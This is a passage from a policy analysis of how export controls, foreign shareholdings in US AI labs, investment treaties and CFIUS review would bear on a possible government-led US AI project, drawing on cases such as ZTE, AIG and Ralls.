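The most serious immediate effect would be the loss of 40,000 chips, which would leave two-fifths of the site empty. The other 60,000 would decline much more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory caused about 220 interruptions in 54 days. If each of those faults had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. Many such faults only require a restart, so the real rate was probably lower.

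If 9% of its chips failed each year, the site would have more than 54,000 working chips after twelve months without replacements. This estimate is rough because GB300 systems pack 72 chips into a liquid-cooled rack, and a broken pump or switch could disable many at once. But technicians could also use parts from broken machines to repair others.

The EAR don't cover published software, so the operator could still download most open-source tools. Nvidia's proprietary firmware and its engineers' help are easier to withhold. The machines could keep running existing models for a long time without either, though security flaws would accumulate and the newest models might not run well.

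Suspending the license wouldn't by itself make the American lab leave. The government could separately order it to, but the owner could then use the lab's share of the 60,000 chips or rent it to someone else. The order would deprive the lab of compute and leave the host with more than before.

Washington might try to prohibit the use of the installed chips as well. The EAR forbid anyone to use or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. But the 60,000 chips arrived lawfully, and suspending the license later doesn't obviously make those deliveries violations. The government would have a better case if the owner had broken a license condition.

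In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator. The wording implies that the bureau thinks it has the power to tell some operators to stop, and might one day do so. It could make ignoring such an instruction expensive for a state company with American suppliers, customers or investments, but it couldn't send anyone to switch off the machines.

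### How close can a license come to an order?

The best objection to the claim that export controls can only block exports is that a license can also require the owner to do something. Washington could approve a shipment on the condition that the owner reserve 80% of the site for a named American lab, or give the national project priority in an emergency. The UAE campus is already reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, which is a similar arrangement.

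Such a condition would be valuable, and is perhaps the closest export law can come to letting Washington command a site. An owner that wanted the chips would have to promise access in advance, and a lab could rely on that promise in ordinary times. But if the owner broke it during a crisis, Washington could only fine the company, revoke the license and refuse the next shipment, none of which would make the site run the project's work. Chavez similarly warns that in the Gulf deals, the host's sovereignty over the buildings and equipment may ultimately override American influence, whatever the parties intended.

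The condition would also weaken as chips were delivered, because an owner that has received them all can put off complying until it needs the next generation. Export controls therefore give Washington the most influence over a site before it has enough chips to be much use to the project.

### Denial as leverage

A threat to deny chip exports can be useful even if it is never carried out. A host government that expects to lose future chips may let the project use the ones it has, and its consent would solve the legal problems that an American order can't. A government that has planned its economy around AI would find the threat hard to ignore. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project for which they had chip information.

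The US government had no authority to appoint directors at ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecom equipment, but it got the company to replace its board by cutting it off from American suppliers. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, after finding that the company had lied about punishing employees who broke sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a department-chosen compliance team for ten years.

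ZTE was unusually vulnerable because it needed a constant supply of American parts for the products it sold. A data center that already has its chips can keep running for much longer without new supplies. A national project in a crisis might also need compute within weeks, too soon for the loss of spare parts or future chips to have much effect on the data center.

A host state may have something to withhold in return. In May 2025, during a dispute over China's restrictions on rare earth exports, the United States suspended licenses for jet engines that a Chinese aircraft maker needed. It restored them in early July as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare earth shipments. The suspension may have helped bring about the deal, but Washington had to lift its own restrictions to get it. The UAE could use its air base and its investments in the United States to bargain in a similar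 way.

Threats also become less effective if buyers come to expect them. Richardson and colleagues warn that foreign companies may gradually adopt substitutes or reorganize their supply chains to avoid American rules. Chavez adds that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu are building AI infrastructure abroad without waiting for Washington's decisions. He considers revoking a license a costly last resort because it usually comes after the damage is done.

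This has happened with other technologies. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under the same strict controls as weapons. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by marketing satellites without the controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. American manufacturers complained for years that they were losing sales, and in 2013 Congress allowed the president to loosen the controls.

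Replacing AI chips is harder, since a buyer needs large numbers of them, fast connections between them and software that works with both. The US government is also trying to restrict the main alternative, Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using them could violate US export rules, because they had probably been made with American technology. A Gulf state that depended on American protection might take that warning seriously, but it would have less reason to if it had just lost its American chips.

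A single cutoff in a real emergency would probably not drive many buyers away, especially if Washington restored supplies afterward. Regular threats over trade, investment or diplomatic quarrels would do more harm, because every government planning a data center would have to allow for them. The November rule increases this risk because it adds Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil to the countries that need licenses and includes a warning to host governments of wider penalties.

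## Who are the foreign investors in US labs, and what protects their stakes?

Some of the foreign states that host American compute also own parts of the labs. The largest foreign stake belongs to a private company, SoftBank of Japan, which owns about 13% of OpenAI. State-owned or state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own stakes in several labs, mostly of undisclosed size. As far as public documents show, none of these investors has enough votes to keep a lab out of a national project.

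Google DeepMind and Meta's lab matter less to this question. Foreign funds own many shares in their parent companies, but the founders control a majority of the shareholder votes at each.

### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank has paid $64.6 billion for its OpenAI shares. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* reports that the company spent $34.6 billion between September 2024 and February 2026. SoftBank then agreed to pay another $30 billion in equal parts in April, July and October 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that the company held about 11% of OpenAI in December 2025, and the 2026 payments raised that stake to about 13%.

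SoftBank's OpenAI shares belong to its Vision Fund 2. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi supplied most of the outside money for the first Vision Fund, but SoftBank and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, financed the second. The Gulf states therefore don't own part of OpenAI through SoftBank.

SoftBank has no publicly known seat on OpenAI's board. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard 2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board. Those percentages date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and later share sales have presumably reduced both.

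SoftBank holds preferred shares in OpenAI. Under the 2025 terms, set out in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, they were to carry a "1x liquidation preference". This normally means that if someone buys or winds up the company, the investor gets its original money back before common shareholders receive anything. If the government merged OpenAI into another company at a low price, such a clause could protect SoftBank better than its votes would. But the shares bought in 2026 turn into common shares if OpenAI goes public, and would then lose the preference.

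### The sovereign funds

Singapore's GIC, which invests the country's reserves, has been the most visible foreign investor in Anthropic. GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in the company's $13 billion Series F funding round in September 2025 (Anthropic 2025). In February 2026, GIC and the American firm Coatue led the $30 billion Series G at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC 2026). The Series H later that year raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Zawya, which also reports that Qatar joined both 2026 rounds. Anthropic names GIC as one of the leaders of the Series H, and lists Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's other state investor, Temasek, as significant participants.

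These announcements don't give the size of each stake, but the prices imply a rough upper limit. The three rounds sold about 7%, 8% and 7% of Anthropic, or about a fifth of the company before its stock market listing, after allowing for dilution. American investors bought much of that, so the foreign funds together probably own far less than a fifth, unless they also acquired shares elsewhere.

When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of them. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

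Saudi Arabia's disclosed holdings are in SpaceXAI. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Humain's shares became SpaceX shares, about 0.25% of the combined company, which was then valued at $1.25 trillion. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, also owned shares in xAI, as did MGX, the Oman Investment Authority and Qatar's fund. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, starting with a funding round in October 2024.

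| Lab | Foreign investor | Known holding | Votes and board rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% in October 2026 | No known board seat |
| OpenAI | MGX | Undisclosed, since 2024 | None known |
| Anthropic | GIC, Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX | Undisclosed | Probably one vote per share, in a pool that can't outvote the founders |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker | Undisclosed, since November 2026 | No vote on general matters |
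| SpaceXAI | Humain | $3 billion, now in SpaceX shares | None known |
| SpaceXAI | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Kingdom Holding, Oman Investment Authority | Mostly undisclosed | None known |

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). The listing made it easier for foreigners to own shares in Anthropic but gave them very little say in running it.

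According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share, held by the seven co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the public's Class A shares divide the other 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven directors, with the general vote deciding the other three.

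The filing warns Class A holders that they generally can't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). One exception could matter in a national project. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. So if the founders deadlocked over a merger, the other shareholders, including the foreign funds, would decide it.

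Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%, hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no general vote. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing also hold Class N shares, and TSMC Partners was the only foreign buyer among them. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so a sovereign fund could gain votes by buying Amazon's shares, but only within the 49.9%.

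The sovereign funds probably hold Class A shares, because the filing describes Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners". As private investors, the funds may have had contractual rights to information or a veto over certain changes, but such rights usually end when a company goes public. American securities rules then limit what the company can tell selected shareholders in private. In return, the funds can eventually sell their shares on the open market. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the listing as a success for MGX, but the gain was financial and did not include a seat on the board for Abu Dhabi.

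### What can a minority shareholder block?

A minority shareholder can do little about the most likely form of national project, in which a lab signs a contract to work for the government. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered as public benefit corporations, the board normally makes that decision without a shareholder vote. Shareholders don't vote on a binding order under the Defense Production Act either.

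A merger of the labs, by contrast, would generally need the approval of a majority of the shares entitled to vote under Delaware law, and an abstention counts as a vote against. SoftBank could not block a merger alone with its 13% of OpenAI. Together, SoftBank and Microsoft would have at most about 40%, and the merger could still pass if five-sixths of the remaining shares supported it. Private investors often negotiate a separate veto for their class of shares, but nobody has disclosed whether SoftBank has one. At Anthropic, the founders could win the shareholder vote by themselves, though the board would have to approve the deal first.

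Shareholders outvoted on a merger can usually ask a court for the fair value of their shares in cash. They can also sue the directors for neglecting their duties, and in a public benefit corporation an investor with 2% of the shares can sue over how the board balances profit against the company's public mission. A judge might delay a voluntary merger because of these lawsuits, but if the merger followed a valid government order, the directors would have a strong defense.

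Shareholders also have difficulty recovering money when the government acts against their company. In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG and demanded almost 80% of its shares in return. Starr International, a company registered in Panama that owned about 12% of AIG, sued because the deal diluted its stake. In 2015 a judge found that the government had no legal right to the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG's stock would have been worthless without the rescue. Two years later an appeals court threw out the claim, ruling that it belonged to AIG, not Starr.

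SoftBank's position at OpenAI would resemble Starr's if the government took new shares in the lab or made it work below cost. SoftBank could show a loss more easily than Starr could, because the government would not be rescuing OpenAI. It would still have to explain why a shareholder should bring the claim when OpenAI's board had chosen not to.

Investors can have influence without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within four days, after an employee revolt and what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls "huge pressure from investors". The investors could not overrule the board, but most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave, and Microsoft, an American investor, had offered them jobs. A foreign fund could not make a comparable offer to researchers working on a classified American project.

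### Foreign-owned data centers on American soil

SoftBank's most important physical AI assets are in the United States. Its California-based subsidiary, SB Energy, is building a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas. Singh writes in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SB Energy is also expected to build, own and operate an 8-gigawatt complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for twenty years. If completed, the Ohio complex would draw eight times as much power as Stargate UAE.

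SoftBank has also expanded by buying into other companies' data centers. In December 2025 it agreed to acquire DigitalBridge for $4.04 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). DigitalBridge is an American investment firm whose funds own shares in large data center companies, including Vantage and Switch.

MGX was one of Stargate's original investors. In October 2025 it joined a group led by the American investment manager BlackRock that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts in operation or planned, in the United States and Latin America. Its American sites and the two that Core42 runs in Texas and New York give Abu Dhabi a growing role in the US data center industry.

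The US government would still have power over the machines. A rated order binds a company in the United States wherever its shareholders live. American courts can order the local managers to comply and fine them if they refuse, and marshals can enter the building. The operator's staff, bank accounts and electricity supply are also in the country. The legal problems in the Fruehauf and Dresser disputes would work in Washington's favor here, because the United States would be the host state.

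If SoftBank told SB Energy to ignore an order, SB Energy's directors would face an American judge. The Japanese government could object through its embassy, but it would have no police at the site.

Like Nscale at Narvik, SB Energy would have little reason to resist an order to its tenant, OpenAI, as long as it still received rent. OpenAI also has a financial interest in SB Energy. The News International's *OpenAI receives $5.5B in SB Energy warrants ahead of SoftBank IPO* (2026) reports that SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) worth an estimated $5.5 billion.

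Foreign owners have more influence over data centers they haven't built yet than over finished ones. Epoch AI estimates a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt for Stargate UAE. At that rate, 8 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion, though SoftBank may not be paying for the chips. The government can redirect a finished data center far more easily than it can make a reluctant Japanese company raise that much money for the next one.

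### Which investors have a treaty?

If the government took a foreign investor's property outright, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1931 for owners from friendly countries. Treaties also protect investors from some countries.

| Investor's country | Agreement in force | Who can bring a claim | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation (1953) | The Japanese government | International Court of Justice |
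| Singapore | Free trade agreement, chapter 15 (2004) | The investor | International arbitration |
| Oman | Free trade agreement, chapter 10 (2009) | The investor | International arbitration |
| Bahrain | Bilateral investment treaty (2001) | The investor | International arbitration |
| UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | Framework agreements for trade talks | Nobody | None |

The Gulf states with the largest AI investments have the weakest treaty protection. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have agreed with the United States to hold regular talks about trade and investment, but those agreements give investors no right to compensation and no tribunal to hear their claims. Their governments could still argue that customary international law requires payment for expropriated property, but they would need American consent to take the case to an international court.

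A Gulf fund might try to get around this by investing through a company in Singapore. But the Singapore agreement lets the United States deny its benefits to a company that outsiders own and that has no substantial business in Singapore.

The Japanese treaty bars either country from taking property of the other's companies except for a public purpose and with prompt payment of just compensation. SoftBank's structure makes this protection harder to invoke, because Vision Fund 2 is registered in Jersey and SB Energy is an American company. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Japanese company's American subsidiary does not count as a Japanese company under the treaty. A protocol partly solves this problem by extending the compensation rule to interests that Japanese companies hold indirectly.

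GIC and Temasek have stronger procedural rights because they don't need their government to take up the case. The Singapore agreement protects shares as well as factories, and it covers state-owned investors. It requires any expropriation to serve a public purpose, follow due process, avoid discrimination and come with prompt, adequate compensation. A one-year order to use a lab's computers might not count as expropriation, especially if the government paid the lab a normal price. Investors would find it even harder to show that diluting a small shareholding was expropriation.

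### Could a claim stop a takeover?

A treaty claim would almost certainly come too late to prevent a takeover and would win money at most. Under the Singapore agreement, an investor has to wait six months after the events before starting arbitration, and the tribunal cannot order a government to suspend the disputed measure while the case goes on. The tribunal can award damages or the return of property, but the United States can choose to pay damages instead.

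The agreement also has an exception for measures that a country "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. That wording leaves much of the judgment to the country invoking it. A government-led project to build the most powerful AI systems would probably begin in a crisis with China, which would give the United States an obvious reason to invoke the exception. By the end of 2024, the United States had never lost a treaty case brought by an investor.

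The Japanese treaty also has a security exception, but without the word "considers". The International Court of Justice has reviewed similar clauses in other American treaties and decided for itself whether a measure was necessary. Japan would therefore have a better chance of getting a court to review whether a US measure was necessary, though it might be reluctant to sue its main military ally.

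The nearest precedent began in 1968, when the mayor of Palermo, Italy, requisitioned an electronics factory that its American owner, Raytheon, had been preparing to close. The United States later sued Italy under a friendship treaty much like the Japanese one. In 1989, twenty-one years after the requisition, the court ruled for Italy by four votes to one. Italian officials had found the mayor's order unlawful, but the judges were not convinced that it had caused the loss, because the factory was already close to insolvency. SoftBank would have an easier time proving that its shares were worth something, but it could expect to wait almost as long for a ruling.

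The International Court of Justice can issue urgent orders before it decides a case, but it can't enforce them. In October 2018, in a case Iran brought under a 1955 friendship treaty, the court ordered the United States to lift some sanctions. Washington announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. The treaty with Japan requires a year's notice, so withdrawal would not defeat a claim over a takeover that had already happened, but it would show that a judgment was likely to change little. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the international court's judgments don't automatically bind American courts.

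American courts are the better place to seek an injunction, and foreigners can sue there without a treaty. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it, and he gave them back. The mills were American, but SB Energy could make the same argument. The argument would fail if Congress had clearly authorized the seizure.

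### Could investors withhold their money?

Investors can hold back money they have promised, but they can't take back what they have already paid for shares. A fund that wants to leave has to sell its shares to another investor. The sale may push down the share price, which would make the lab's next fundraising more expensive.

Funding that SoftBank had not yet paid has already put pressure on OpenAI. Under the March 2025 agreement, SoftBank would cut the second part of its funding from $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring, with a first deadline at the end of that year. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October, and SoftBank and its partners paid in full. The $20 billion at stake gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry, but SoftBank's condition was only one cause, since Microsoft and two state attorneys general also shaped the result.

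SoftBank no longer has that leverage. It made the last of its three 2026 payments on October 1 and has no publicly known obligation to buy more OpenAI shares. It could still refuse to join the next funding round or slow construction in Ohio, but OpenAI could raise money elsewhere. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that the company expected to raise at least $60 billion by going public, twice what SoftBank paid in 2026.

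Anthropic is harder still to pressure, at least for the next year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October and that its operations were bringing in cash. According to Zinner, it kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Together, these sums give it roughly $250 billion to cover the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that fall due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026.

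Anthropic's longer-term commitments are much larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz estimates total compute commitments at around $800 billion, and Zinner, using the final prospectus, gives a total of about $900 billion. Anthropic will have to earn most of that or raise more money from investors, and a foreign fund with tens of billions to spend might then ask for something in return.

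In a 2025 message to employees, which Wired published, Dario Amodei wrote that Gulf investors could gain "soft power" through the implicit promise of money in later rounds. He thought Anthropic should see how much it could raise without making concessions, and refuse any the investors asked for. Anthropic's stock market listing has made refusing easier, because the company can now sell shares to the public.

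SoftBank would also hurt itself by attacking OpenAI's value. By the end of September 2026, it had invested $54.6 billion in OpenAI and valued that stake at $99.6 billion, Singh reports. SoftBank borrowed much of the money. In March it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to invest in OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. It has since repaid what it drew from that loan, but it funded its October payment to OpenAI with new bonds, as 每日经济新闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports.

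Another $10 billion loan is linked directly to OpenAI's shares. SoftBank has not pledged the shares, but if their value falls far enough, it may have to put up more cash or repay early. Banks were wary of an earlier version of such a loan, and SoftBank had to offer a corporate guarantee to restart the talks (Stanciuc, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, 2026). On November 20, SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 16.58% during a general decline in Asian technology stocks (EconoTimes, *SoftBank Shares Tumble*, 2026). A public fight with OpenAI or the US government could easily do more damage.

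The Gulf funds are less vulnerable because they have little need to borrow and a lab is a small part of what they own. Their governments could also threaten to withhold much more than a funding round, such as the $1.4 trillion of investment the UAE has pledged. But carrying out such threats would be expensive. In 2016 Saudi Arabia reportedly warned that it might sell up to $750 billion of American assets if Congress let families of the September 11 victims sue the kingdom. Congress passed the law over President Obama's veto, and no sale on that scale followed.

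If Congress paid for a national project's chips and power, as Aschenbrenner expected, foreign investors would lose more of their financial leverage because the labs would need much less money from Abu Dhabi or Tokyo. The investors' leverage is strongest before that point, while the labs are still private companies racing to build and the president is still negotiating with them. A foreign investor that wanted to protect its stake would do best to ask for guarantees during that period, as a condition of its next payment.

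## Would CFIUS review block a national project or help it?

A foreign investor that asked a lab for guarantees before its next payment might attract the attention of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. The committee would probably have less reason to object to combining the labs, even with their Japanese, Emirati and Singaporean shareholders, because it looks for deals that give foreigners control or influence, and most ways of combining the labs would leave foreign investors with less of both. Its members also work for the president, who would be leading the project.

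The Treasury secretary chairs the committee, and the other voting members include the attorney general and the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security. The committee's powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act and do not expire, unlike the president's power to issue rated orders under the same act.

### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses that power. These matters include merging the company, selling its main assets, closing research facilities and dismissing senior managers.

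Under CFIUS rules, whether a foreign investor controls a company depends less on the size of its stake than on the rights that come with it. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7% of the shares has control if it can terminate significant contracts, and one with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control, as long as its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. SoftBank has about 13% of OpenAI and no known board seat, so on the public facts it does not control the company.

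An undisclosed veto over mergers could change that. The regulation lists some vetoes that don't amount to control, such as a veto over selling all of a company's assets. A general veto over mergers is not on the list, and CFIUS judges unlisted rights case by case. A foreign investor who can block a lab's merger might therefore count as controlling the lab, and the government could review how the investor got that power.

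Since February 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review many smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a stake of any size can qualify if it gives the investor access to nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer on the board, or a say in certain sensitive decisions beyond voting its shares. The Code's *§ 800.301* and the sections that follow it include the example of a 4% stake with the right to send an observer to board meetings.

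The frontier labs very probably belong to this group of companies, because they hold data on far more than a million people, often about their health or finances, and the rules treat large collections of such data as sensitive. The labs may also qualify through "critical technology", which mostly means items on the export control lists. It is uncertain how much of a lab's work is on those lists now that the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled some model weights, is gone.

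CFIUS usually cannot review a passive stake. A holding of 10% or less that is solely a passive investment does not count as control, and CFIUS cannot review a larger minority stake either if it brings neither control nor any of the listed rights. Foreign funds that hold ordinary Anthropic shares, with one vote per share and no special access, probably fall into this category.

### Filing, deadlines and outcomes

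Most filings are voluntary, with two main exceptions. The first is for investors in which a foreign state has a large stake. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, such an investor must file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. No sovereign fund is known to hold close to 25% of a lab.

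The second exception could apply to much smaller stakes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when the company has critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor, and the investor would gain control or one of the listed rights. Because American export rules are stricter for the Gulf than for Japan, MGX would be more likely than SoftBank to have to file for the same board seat. The parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal, and the penalty for failing to do so can be as high as the deal's value.

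A full review can take 120 days under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565*. The committee has 45 days for a first review, another 45 for an investigation and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Companies can instead file a short declaration, which gets a response within 30 days. A difficult case may take longer because companies often withdraw their notice and refile to gain time. A lapse in government funding also pauses the deadlines.

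CFIUS can approve a deal, approve it with conditions or refer it to the president. For example, when SoftBank bought the phone company Sprint in 2013, it agreed that the government could approve one of Sprint's directors and that Sprint would remove some Chinese equipment from its network. Such conditions must address a risk that the deal itself creates, and the government must be able to check that the parties comply.

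The president can suspend or prohibit a deal, or order the investor to sell what it has already bought. He must first find that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and that other laws don't give him adequate powers. Courts can't review those findings. Presidents have issued about a dozen such orders since 1990, partly because companies tend to abandon a deal once they learn CFIUS opposes it.

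### What Ralls won

In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy installation in Oregon without first asking CFIUS for approval. The committee ordered Ralls to stop work, President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects, and Ralls sued.

In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the president's order had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The company owned the projects under state law, and it had not given up its constitutional rights by failing to seek approval in advance. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) that the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but not from reviewing how he reached it.

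Ralls won only the right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). The court did not question whether the wind farms were a threat, and the government could keep its classified evidence secret. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls did not get to build the wind farms.

SoftBank would have the same procedural rights if a president ordered it to sell its OpenAI shares. The government would have to give it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer, a process that might take weeks. If the government skipped those steps, SoftBank could ask a court to set the order aside, but the president could then follow the proper procedure and issue it again.

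### Which countries get lighter treatment?

CFIUS does not review non-controlling stakes taken by qualifying investors from a few close allies, and it exempts those investors from some filing requirements. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) named Australia, Canada and Britain, and the department added New Zealand in 2022. At the beginning of 2025 the list still had only those four countries, which left out Japan and all the Gulf states. CFIUS can still review a deal that would give an investor from one of the four control of an American company.

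In January 2025 President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, even though Japan is a US ally. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on conditions that included a "golden share" for the government. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

The Trump administration is also preparing a faster process for investors it trusts. In the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the president called for a fast track for investment from allied and partner countries, including investment in advanced technology, on condition that the investors avoid partnering with American adversaries. According to the committee's website, the Treasury Department announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025 and has been testing it with some of the investors that file most often.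 These investors answer a long questionnaire in advance, so officials already know about them when a deal comes in.

The Known Investor Program is still a pilot. The Treasury Department asked for public comments in February 2026, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that officials now expect to introduce the program in 2027. The department's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions* describes the eligibility rules as still under development. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* summarizes the proposed criteria as a record of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance history and limited ties to adversary countries.

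The last criterion could be awkward for Gulf funds with Chinese partners, and perhaps for SoftBank, whose first Vision Fund invested in TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The law firm Pillsbury expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS regards as low-risk. Membership would save time but would not entitle an investor to approval. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that members would still have to file whenever the rules require it.

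### What is known about reviews of AI investments

The law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so the public usually learns of a review only if a company discloses it, someone leaks it or the dispute goes to court. So the lack of a public decision on SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, or on the Gulf funds' stakes in the labs, is poor evidence that CFIUS has never looked at them. CFIUS may also have had nothing to review if the investors received no special rights.

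More is known about Gulf investments in two AI chip companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian startup that Sam Altman had also backed. In 2024 a CFIUS review of G42's planned $335 million investment in the chipmaker Cerebras delayed the company's stock market listing. G42 agreed to take non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

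These cases suggest that CFIUS closely scrutinizes Gulf investment in AI, but that an investor willing to give up influence can often keep its financial stake. Both cases began under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has been more welcoming to Gulf investors.

### Three ways to combine the labs

If the US government bought or seized OpenAI, CFIUS would have nothing to review, because the government is not a foreign person and SoftBank would end up with less influence or none. The same would be true if the government took new shares in the lab and diluted the other shareholders. An order under the Defense Production Act to run the project's work would not change the lab's ownership. Foreign shareholders might have claims for compensation, but those would go to a court or tribunal.

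A merger of two American labs would probably escape review as well. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth the same and merged by exchanging shares, SoftBank's 13% of OpenAI would become 6.5% of the new company. MGX, which owns shares in both, would hold a percentage between its two current ones. Neither investor would gain control. The merger also would not be an acquisition by a foreign person, since neither lab is under foreign control as far as is publicly known.

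CFIUS would consider whether foreign investors act together, not just how much they own in total. In one of the regulation's examples, five unrelated foreign investors together own half of a company. They control it if they have agreed to vote as a bloc, but not if each votes independently. The committee would look more closely at funds that belong to the same government, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX and Mubadala. But Abu Dhabi's funds would probably still hold a small combined share of a merged lab, and under the regulation common ownership is a factor to consider, not proof of control.

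Side deals could bring the merger under review. If SoftBank received a board seat in return for its support, or exchanged SB Energy's data centers for a much larger share of the merged company, CFIUS could examine the new rights even if it had no interest in the merger. The companies could avoid this by paying SoftBank in cash or in shares without special rights.

A merger that included Google DeepMind could face a review that the US government doesn't control. DeepMind is based in London, and Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 requires government approval before a new owner takes more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. A deal completed without that approval is void under British law. Britain might welcome an allied project, but it could ask for a share in the results or a promise to keep research jobs in London, even if every shareholder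 in the new owner were American.

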